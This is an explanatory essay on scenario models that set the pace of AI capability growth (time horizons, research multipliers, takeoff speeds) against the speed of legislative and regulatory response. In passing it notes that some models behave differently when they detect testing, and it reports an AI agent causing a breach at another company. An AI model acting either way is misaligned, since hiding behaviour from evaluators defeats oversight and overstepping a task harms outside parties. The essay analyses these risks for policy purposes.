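# Modelling AI progress against the speed of human and institutional response

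## Why scenario models compare two speeds

A scenario model of advanced AI is a detailed account, in prose or equations, of how AI systems might develop over some years and how companies, governments and the public might respond. Most such models compare how fast AI systems gain new abilities with how fast people notice that an ability is dangerous, agree on what to do, and do it. The purpose is to judge whether people will have had time to respond by the time a dangerous ability appears.

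Scenario models compare the speed of AI progress with the speed of human and institutional response because the risk depends on the gap between them and on what can go wrong while institutions catch up. Monthly changes in a technology need not cause trouble if regulators can act within a week, and a regulator that takes ten years may be quick enough for a technology that changes over fifty. Scholars of law and technology were studying this gap long before large AI models existed, and much of the AI literature starts from their work.

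### The pacing problem and the dilemma of control

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) makes the case for it at book length. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that the gap is widening because technologies develop at an accelerating pace while legislatures gridlock, agencies take longer to write rules, and courts remain slow. He argues that this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules.

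Legislatures act slowly, but they also tend to write laws as if conditions won't change, and working faster wouldn't necessarily prevent that mistake. In 1990 the US Congress tied a graduated series of requirements for polluted areas to the ozone standard then in force, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense.

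Marchant saw two ways to close the gap: slow the technology down, or make the law better at adapting. Based on history, he thought the first was highly unlikely, at least for technologies of great economic or military value. Proposals to pause AI development return to the first option.

If lawmakers leave researchers alone until a technology nears the market, they may be too late to change it. Andrew Askland argued in his introduction to the 2011 volume that technologies become "locked in" as other systems grow up around them. A change that would have been easy at the design stage then becomes difficult or impossible.

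David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). The dilemma itself concerns knowledge and power rather than speed, but speed affects how severe it is. There may be a period when people know enough and can still act, and a technology that spreads quickly shortens that period.

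Collingridge still saw ways to control technology, including keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose errors people can correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

Regulators have also done better than the dilemma alone suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies managed many risks well. Regulators usually started late; millions of polluting cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began to clean up their exhaust. They still caught up, largely because even new machines release pollutants whose physics and chemistry scientists already understand. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse in advance, but engineers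 could build in several layers of protection, and the danger came from a limited number of facilities run by competent operators.

But the article counts catching up late as success only where the damage builds gradually and people can undo it. Its list of difficult cases also includes technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities, which fairly describes general-purpose AI. However, only a few companies train the most capable models, so AI shares one of the features that made aviation and nuclear power manageable.

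### Three speeds of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns a case in which catching up late might not be possible. Bostrom asked how long the "takeoff" from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it would last. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* describes the curve he drew. Machine intelligence passes the human level and then reaches a "crossover", after which the AI supplies most of the inputs to its own improvement. Later it matches all of human civilisation, and finally it reaches what Bostrom called strong superintelligence.

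He sorted takeoffs by duration, and attached to each an estimate of how much room it leaves for human deliberation:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People have time to adapt their institutions and respond as they go.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which is long enough for existing institutions to act and too short to rebuild most of them.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Deliberation plays almost no part, and the outcome rests on preparations that people made beforehand.

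The chapter summary *Superintelligence* (2020) quotes Bostrom on the fast takeoff: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." He did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought fast and moderate ones deserved serious attention.

Comparing the two speeds is most useful when takeoff is moderate, because that is when the speed of the response affects the outcome most. If takeoff takes a century, ordinary politics is probably quick enough, and saving a few months hardly matters. If it takes an afternoon, institutions have no time to respond, and only earlier preparation can help.

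### The mismatch as people describe it in 2026

Dangerous capabilities can also arrive well before any takeoff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesises research on AI risks and drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It notes that today's best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

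One of its examples resembles the ozone case. Some current rules use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to determine whether it needs extra risk management. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. A threshold on training does not count that computing power, so the rule can stop serving its purpose even if everyone follows it.

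Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predicament the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that he worried about entrenching a technology, whereas the danger of acting early here is entrenching a bad rule. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem more directly to AI policy, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

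In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed policymakers' growing willingness to act but worried that their early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI progress. The US Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he argued that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also saw a risk in acting too soon. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can direct most of the compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the largest risks. The company therefore asked at first only for transparency laws, which Amodei now considers insufficient.

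His figure of a year reflects a worry rather than a measurement, and he is an interested party. Anthropic develops and sells the kind of model his proposed rules would cover, and it published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised substantial financial backing for it. Testing requirements would cost Anthropic money, but they might burden smaller rivals more, and a warning about the power of AI is also a kind of advertisement for it. None of this makes the claim false. The broader contrast between months and years also appears in the report by Bengio and colleagues, who had full discretion over its content, although Anthropic was among the many organisations that reviewed it.

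Slow institutions can also do harm by delaying AI's benefits. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he fears this would delay many AI-designed medicines. He wants drug regulators to accept new evidence more quickly, although he also wants stricter regulation of AI.

### Forecasts, scenarios, models and recommendations

Amodei's essay mixes statements of different kinds, as much of this literature does, and each kind needs a different test.

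A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and it can later be checked against events. Amodei makes a conditional forecast when he writes that his "country of geniuses" will probably arrive if the trend linking computing power to capability continues for another year or two.

A scenario works out one possible future in enough detail to test assumptions and plans. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a well-known example. A scenario can be useful even if it does not come true, as long as each step could plausibly follow from the one before. Bengio and colleagues therefore list scenario planning separately from forecasting as a method for identifying risks.

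A quantitative model states relations between quantities and derives results from them. One of the simplest models relating the two speeds assumes that some measure of capability doubles every *D* months and that a response takes *L* months. By the time the response is in place, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). For example, if capability doubles every six months and the response takes two years, the factor is 2^4, or 16. Because the relation is exponential, each further delay of *D* months doubles the factor again. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model does not show how much danger a sixteenfold rise would bring. One can also dispute its inputs or its structure, such as the assumption that growth stays exponential.

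Amodei recommends that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power, and that governments have the authority to block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks. A reader could accept either this proposal or his forecast without accepting the other. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

### The stages of a response

"Response" covers a sequence of separate tasks, and a model that gives it a single number doesn't show how long each task takes. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about AI in robots and other machines, says that institutions must "observe, interpret, and respond". It helps to divide "respond" into three stages, making five in total.

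1. **Detect.** Someone records a sign of the problem. This is harder than it sounds, because some models behave differently when they can tell that they are under test, and developers hold much of the relevant information themselves.
2. **Interpret.** People work out what the sign means and whether it is serious. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, so the same test result can support several readings.
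3. **Decide.** Someone with authority chooses a measure. Here competition matters, since a company that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to one that does not.
4. **Implement.** Officials or engineers turn the decision into a working rule, a technical control or a funded programme.
5. **Comply.** The companies and users whom the measure covers change what they do. A developer in another country may be beyond its reach.

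The response lag is the time from the first detectable sign of a problem until a measure is in force. Liu uses a looser definition, in which the opening of a formal regulatory review also ends the lag, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. This can make the lag shorter. He also warns that response speed can mislead if coverage is ignored, because officials who respond promptly to every deployment they can see may still be far behind if they can see only a few.

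The response window is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. An invented example shows how the window relates to the lag. On 2 March, an evaluator's log records an AI model breaking into a copy of the software that runs a power grid, but nobody understands what this means. On 30 March, a second test confirms the result, and the evaluator warns the regulator. On 20 April, the regulator decides to restrict access to the model. On 25 May, criminals use the model to attack a real grid. The regulator's order takes effect on 15 June, and the last company complies on 1 July.

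The response lag is 105 days, from 2 March to 15 June. The response window is 56 days, from 30 March to 25 May. Because they start on different dates, the window should be compared with the 77 days from the warning to the order, not with the full lag. The order came 21 days too late. Compliance took another 16 days, which the response lag does not count.

The dates also show which delays mattered. If the regulator had decided on the day of the warning, and every other step had taken as long as it did, the order would have taken effect on 25 May, the day of the attack. If someone had understood the log on 2 March, the order would have taken effect on 18 May, a week before the attack.

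## How capability growth is projected

The time between a warning and the harm depends partly on how quickly AI systems improve. Scenario writers usually draw that improvement as one of three curves:

- On a steady exponential, capability doubles every *D* months, and *D* never changes.
- On an accelerating curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, usually because AI systems do some of the research that improves AI.
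- On a curve that levels off, the doublings get slower and growth eventually stops. The usual formula is the logistic, an S shape that looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling.

The accelerating curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the second takes 8.4 months, the third takes 5.9, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. Nothing real grows to infinity, so anyone who uses this curve also has to decide where it stops.

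### The time horizon and its doubling times

Many exponential projections rest on the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave AI models the same tasks, and worked out how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. For OpenAI's o3, the 50% time horizon was about 110 minutes.

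A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent takes to finish it. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

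METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge, much like a new hire, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a working day. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. The trends were similarly exponential, but the lengths of the horizons differed a great deal.

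Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and published three doubling times, each for a different starting year. The growth factors below equal 2^(*L*/*D*), where *L* is the response time (one or two years) and *D* is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
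|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (over six months) | Models since 2019, with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 measured on the old tasks | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 131 days (over four months) | Models since 2023, new tasks | 7 times | 48 times |
| 89 days (about three months) | Models since 2024, new tasks | 17 times | 300 times |

The 89-day doubling time is based on the shortest period of data, and it is lower partly because the tasks changed. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend between them. The lengths of the long tasks are also poorly established. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest.

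The recent faster growth in AI capabilities may not last. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that companies sped up the trend by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, from 2024. They can't keep scaling it up at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. He therefore leaned towards a return to the slower long-run rate, although he thought it plausible that the trend had begun to accelerate for good.

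Newer measurements haven't settled this, because the tasks have become too easy. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, reports no later logged update. The file gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

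Measured growth can also depend on the success rate used. The 50% horizon roughly doubled from GPT-5.2, at about 5.9 hours, to Opus 4.6, released two months later, but the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The intervals around these estimates are also wide, and METR finds that the two trends are very similar over the longer run. Still, someone asking when criminals could use AI for attacks might accept a 50% success rate, while a company replacing its programmers probably wouldn't.

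A related measure suggests that growth had not slowed by autumn 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the longest tasks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because that test is also close to its ceiling.

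METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR does not use a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve also looks exponential, and small changes in the data can greatly change its estimated ceiling.

### The AI 2027 research multipliers

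Projecting accelerating progress requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) made one for the *AI 2027* scenario in *Takeoff Forecast*. They chose four milestones and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI help. They then estimated how many times faster the work would go with the AI available at each milestone.

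| Milestone | Speed of research compared with people alone | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaper | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the best human researcher | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than any human researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
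| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – |

Calendar time is the human-only time divided by the multiplier. Nineteen years of research would take about nine months at 25 times normal speed and about one month at 250 times. The multiplier rises during this step, which takes four months in the forecast's median dates, from July to November 2027. The calculation assumes no increase in training compute.

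Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast. They set the first multiplier, which measures the overall gain, at only five because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what to try next.

The later multipliers require much more. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calculates one way to reach a 2,500-fold speed-up: choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, no longer wasting half of them through bugs, and running each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. The calculation needs all four improvements, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement.

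The human-only times are even less certain. The 80% range is 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate and 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

A large multiplier doesn't guarantee continuing acceleration, because discoveries may get harder to make as fast as researchers get better at making them. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model both effects in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, starting after AI has taken over AI research and holding compute constant. They use "software" to mean everything that improves AI other than more compute. Software progress in their model depends on cognitive labour and a fixed amount of compute for experiments. AI does the labour, so labour grows in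 proportion to the quality of the software.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the software. Economists often call the number of software doublings per doubling of research *r*. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research quadruples the software, and with it the research workforce. The next doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the last, but four times the workforce does it, so it takes half as long. If *r* is 1, the workforce and the work both double, so each doubling takes the same time and progress stays exponential. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows only about 1.4 times while the work doubles, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last and progress slows.

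Davidson and Houlden's simulation builds on an earlier paper by Daniel Eth and Davidson, who estimated the returns to software research and argued that these returns could allow progress to accelerate. The simulation leaves out new chips and extra spending on compute, both of which Davidson included in other models. This isolates the effect of software, but it makes the result a poor guide to the total speed of progress while companies keep building data centres.

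### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Project rebuilt its projections in December 2025 around a model whose inputs are growing compute, human researchers, AI labour and "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results.

1. The model starts from METR's trend and predicts when the horizon will be long enough for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Slower growth in compute or staff can delay that date, and AI help with research can bring it forward. The modellers' preferred version also has the horizon's doublings get easier as it lengthens.
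2. The Automated Coder runs experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of compute for them. Further gains then depend more on taste. When an AI matches the best human researcher's taste, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers.
3. AI now improves AI without human help. The later milestones are a Superintelligent AI Researcher, then an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and finally artificial superintelligence.

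Better AI makes each experiment more valuable, the results improve the software, and the improved software produces AI with better research taste. This loop accelerates by itself only if taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the model's median case, taste improves too slowly for this, and if it were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. But successive doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

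With median settings, the old model projected a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the restructured model projects one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller projected speedup from AI helping with research before then. Another year comes from including compute for experiments as an input, which the old model left out. The modellers say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

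### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the same kind of acceleration before AI has taken over research completely. They define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed. It occurs when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

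(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from more efficient software) > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first is close to Davidson's *r*. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the third at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The threshold is then 1/6.5, or about 15%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a model one point higher on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

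Cunningham and colleagues compare this with present AI using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when AI's effect was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The true figure is probably lower, because coding is only part of research and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect.

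The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools grew a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. They describe their calibration as very rough and think the feedback is getting stronger.

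Other evidence also suggests that AI speeds up AI research, though most of it comes from the companies themselves. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but this measures code output more than research progress. The company also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models, which is some evidence that Claude's research taste is improving. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but people can misjudge such gains badly. An influential 2025 study found that AI reduced the productivity of the software engineers it studied.

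### What could slow the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. A million extra AI researchers would achieve much less if they had to share the same machines. How much less depends on whether clever experimental design can replace computing power, and an attempt to estimate this from past data was inconclusive. Some software improvements may also help only in larger training runs, so even excellent new algorithms might be of little use until more chips were available.

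Acceleration can also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Even if AI cuts that cost to zero, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while, then slows because the other process still costs as much as before.

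In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, makes a broader case against runaway growth. He agrees that AI models will become central to developing their successors, but expects more waste and repetition as companies apply more agents and compute to a problem. He expects that, in hindsight, progress will look more linear than exponential. METR's data show no such slowdown, but they can no longer track the strongest models.

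These obstacles do not rule out a fast acceleration either. In a note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the self-improvement paper, said they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They thought the least certain link in the loop was the effect of more capable models on the rate of software progress. Higher revenue from better AI could also ease the shortage of compute by letting companies buy more chips.

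### What a scenario builder must choose

Forecasters who accept METR's measurements must still choose a success rate, a doubling time and the horizon their milestone requires. Kokotajlo is unsure whether an Automated Coder needs a time horizon at 80% success of one month or a hundred years. With a doubling time of seven months, AI would reach those two horizons about six years apart.

The shape of the curve matters at least as much. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the accelerating horizon trend with an exponential delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential with a doubling time of about four months gives 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for being this sensitive. Changing the one parameter that controls whether the horizon's doublings get easier can move the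 Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's model drops the accelerating trend and does not project what happens after research is automated.

Anyone building a scenario must also decide which abilities accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement is more likely at first in tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as coding and mathematics. A scenario that assumes equal progress in areas such as political persuasion or laboratory biology needs a separate argument for that assumption.

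The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is just as uncertain. After adjusting the model's results by judgement, Eli Lifland put a 30% chance on it taking less than a year and a 40% chance on it taking more than three years or never happening.

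## How long institutions have taken to respond

A growth factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) depends on the response time *L* as much as on the doubling time *D*. Researchers have measured *D* repeatedly, but estimates of *L* are often based on little more than the remark that laws take years. Response times have ranged from weeks to decades. The US stock-market regulator approved a new safeguard five weeks after a crash in 2010, while governments took 22 years to get from the first plan for controlling nuclear weapons to a treaty against their spread.

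The table gives dates for both kinds of case. The EU dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The California dates come from Plural Policy's legislative record, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). For AI laws, the measured response time starts at the formal proposal. The full response lag is longer because it includes the time people spent noticing a problem and drafting the proposal.

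| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, entry into force | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Same | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Same | 2 December 2027 (scheduled) | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI inside products | Same | 2 August 2028 (scheduled) | 7 years 3 months |
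| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, 7 January 2025 | In effect, 1 January 2026 | Just under 1 year |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced, 23 July 2026 | Not passed by early December 2026 | Over 4 months so far |
| Recombinant DNA | Call for a moratorium, 26 July 1974 | US guidelines, 23 June 1976 | 1 year 11 months |
| Ozone layer | First scientific warning, 28 June 1974 | Montreal Protocol signed 16 September 1987, in force 1 January 1989 | 13 years 3 months to signing, 14 years 6 months to force |
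| Nuclear weapons | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 1 July 1968, in force 5 March 1970 | 22 years to signing, 23 years 9 months to force |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Crash, 19 October 1987 | Regulator's approval, October 1988 | 1 year |
| Single-stock circuit breakers | Crash, 6 May 2010 | Regulator's approval, 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |

At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon of AI models would grow about 70-fold between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, but only 13% in the five weeks it took to introduce single-stock circuit breakers.

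### Where the time went in the EU

The EU's Council and Parliament spent most of the legislative period working out their own positions. The Council, which represents the member governments, took nearly 20 months to agree on one, and Parliament took about 26, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The two then negotiated for six months, from June to December 2023, ending with three days of talks. Votes, signature and publication took almost eight more months.

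The law then took effect only after a delay. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, had to comply from August 2025, but regulators could not enforce the requirements until August 2026.

The rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment, were delayed further. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. An amending law postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. The delay arose during implementation, after the original law had passed. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes it to late technical standards, which were supposed to show companies how to comply, and to member states that were late in setting up oversight bodies.

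The rules will cover high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, more than nine years after the original proposal.

The amending law moved much faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, the Council and Parliament reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote on 16 June. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July. That was eight months after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

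The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, predicted in *The closing window for AI governance* that the AI Act would be difficult to amend. The eight months count only partly against that prediction, because postponing duties is probably easier than imposing them. But the law that postponed the duties also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Negotiators could add the ban to a bill that was already being negotiated and had a deadline nobody wanted to miss.

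### California and the US Congress

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects whistleblowers. The bill spent nearly five months in the Senate and another three and a half in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the final vote to 13 September 2025. The governor signed it 16 days later, and it took effect three months after that.

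The work had started earlier, though. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* traces the law to SB 1047, a broader bill that the same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced in February 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the legislature passed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it. Counting from that first bill, California took about 23 months. The second bill probably moved quickly because legislators had already debated many of the issues and because it required less of the companies.

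Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The White House issued a four-page policy framework in March, but it imposes no obligations, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In September, the White House signed a voluntary accord with technology executives.

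Much of the delay in Congress comes from dividing work among committees. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says they split it into 11 bills to get around this. The bills that went to the Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

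The safety rules for the most capable models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. One dispute is over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding new duties in several areas, while Trahan's revision would let them go beyond the federal rules.

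Legislators can introduce a bill quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, was introduced in the House two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had caused a breach at another company. The bill was still in committee four months later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

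Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Bills the old Congress has not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a single House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

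Congress has known about the issue for longer than the four months in the table. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the most capable models should require a government licence. Three and a half years after that hearing, Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

### Recombinant DNA: stop first, write rules later

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took another 16 months to issue guidelines.

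The long drafting stage mattered less than it might have, because researchers were already holding back from the experiments that worried them most, so the delay mainly meant lost research time. The NIH also did not need a new law, since it funded much of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. Those conditions did not cover privately funded work. Congress considered bills to cover it in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

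### The ozone layer: years of uncertainty, then a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Over the next decade, measurements did not clearly confirm this prediction. Most of the delay in responding therefore came from interpreting the evidence and disagreeing over what action it justified.

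Governments acted sooner where a substitute was ready. The United States banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1978, because manufacturers could use other propellants or pumps. Refrigeration was harder to change. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, dropped its opposition to international limits the next year. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 28 months after the British report.

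Scientists had still not firmly established the cause of the Antarctic loss when governments signed the treaty. The 13-year figure measures only the time to a modest first step. The first version of the treaty required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and governments did not agree on a full phase-out until 1990.

### Nuclear weapons: no agreement between rivals

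The danger of nuclear weapons was obvious without years of research. In June 1946 the US representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first, and the plan was never adopted.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a different bargain from the one Baruch proposed in 1946, when only one country had the bomb. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the other members promised not to acquire any. Governments failed to reach a decision in the 22 years between the two, and the problem changed so much that Baruch's solution was no longer available.

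### Circuit breakers: rules under existing powers

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost 22.6%. A presidential task force recommended circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall in prices, in January 1988, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the exchanges' rules that October. Working out what had happened took less than three months, and agreeing on rules took about nine more.

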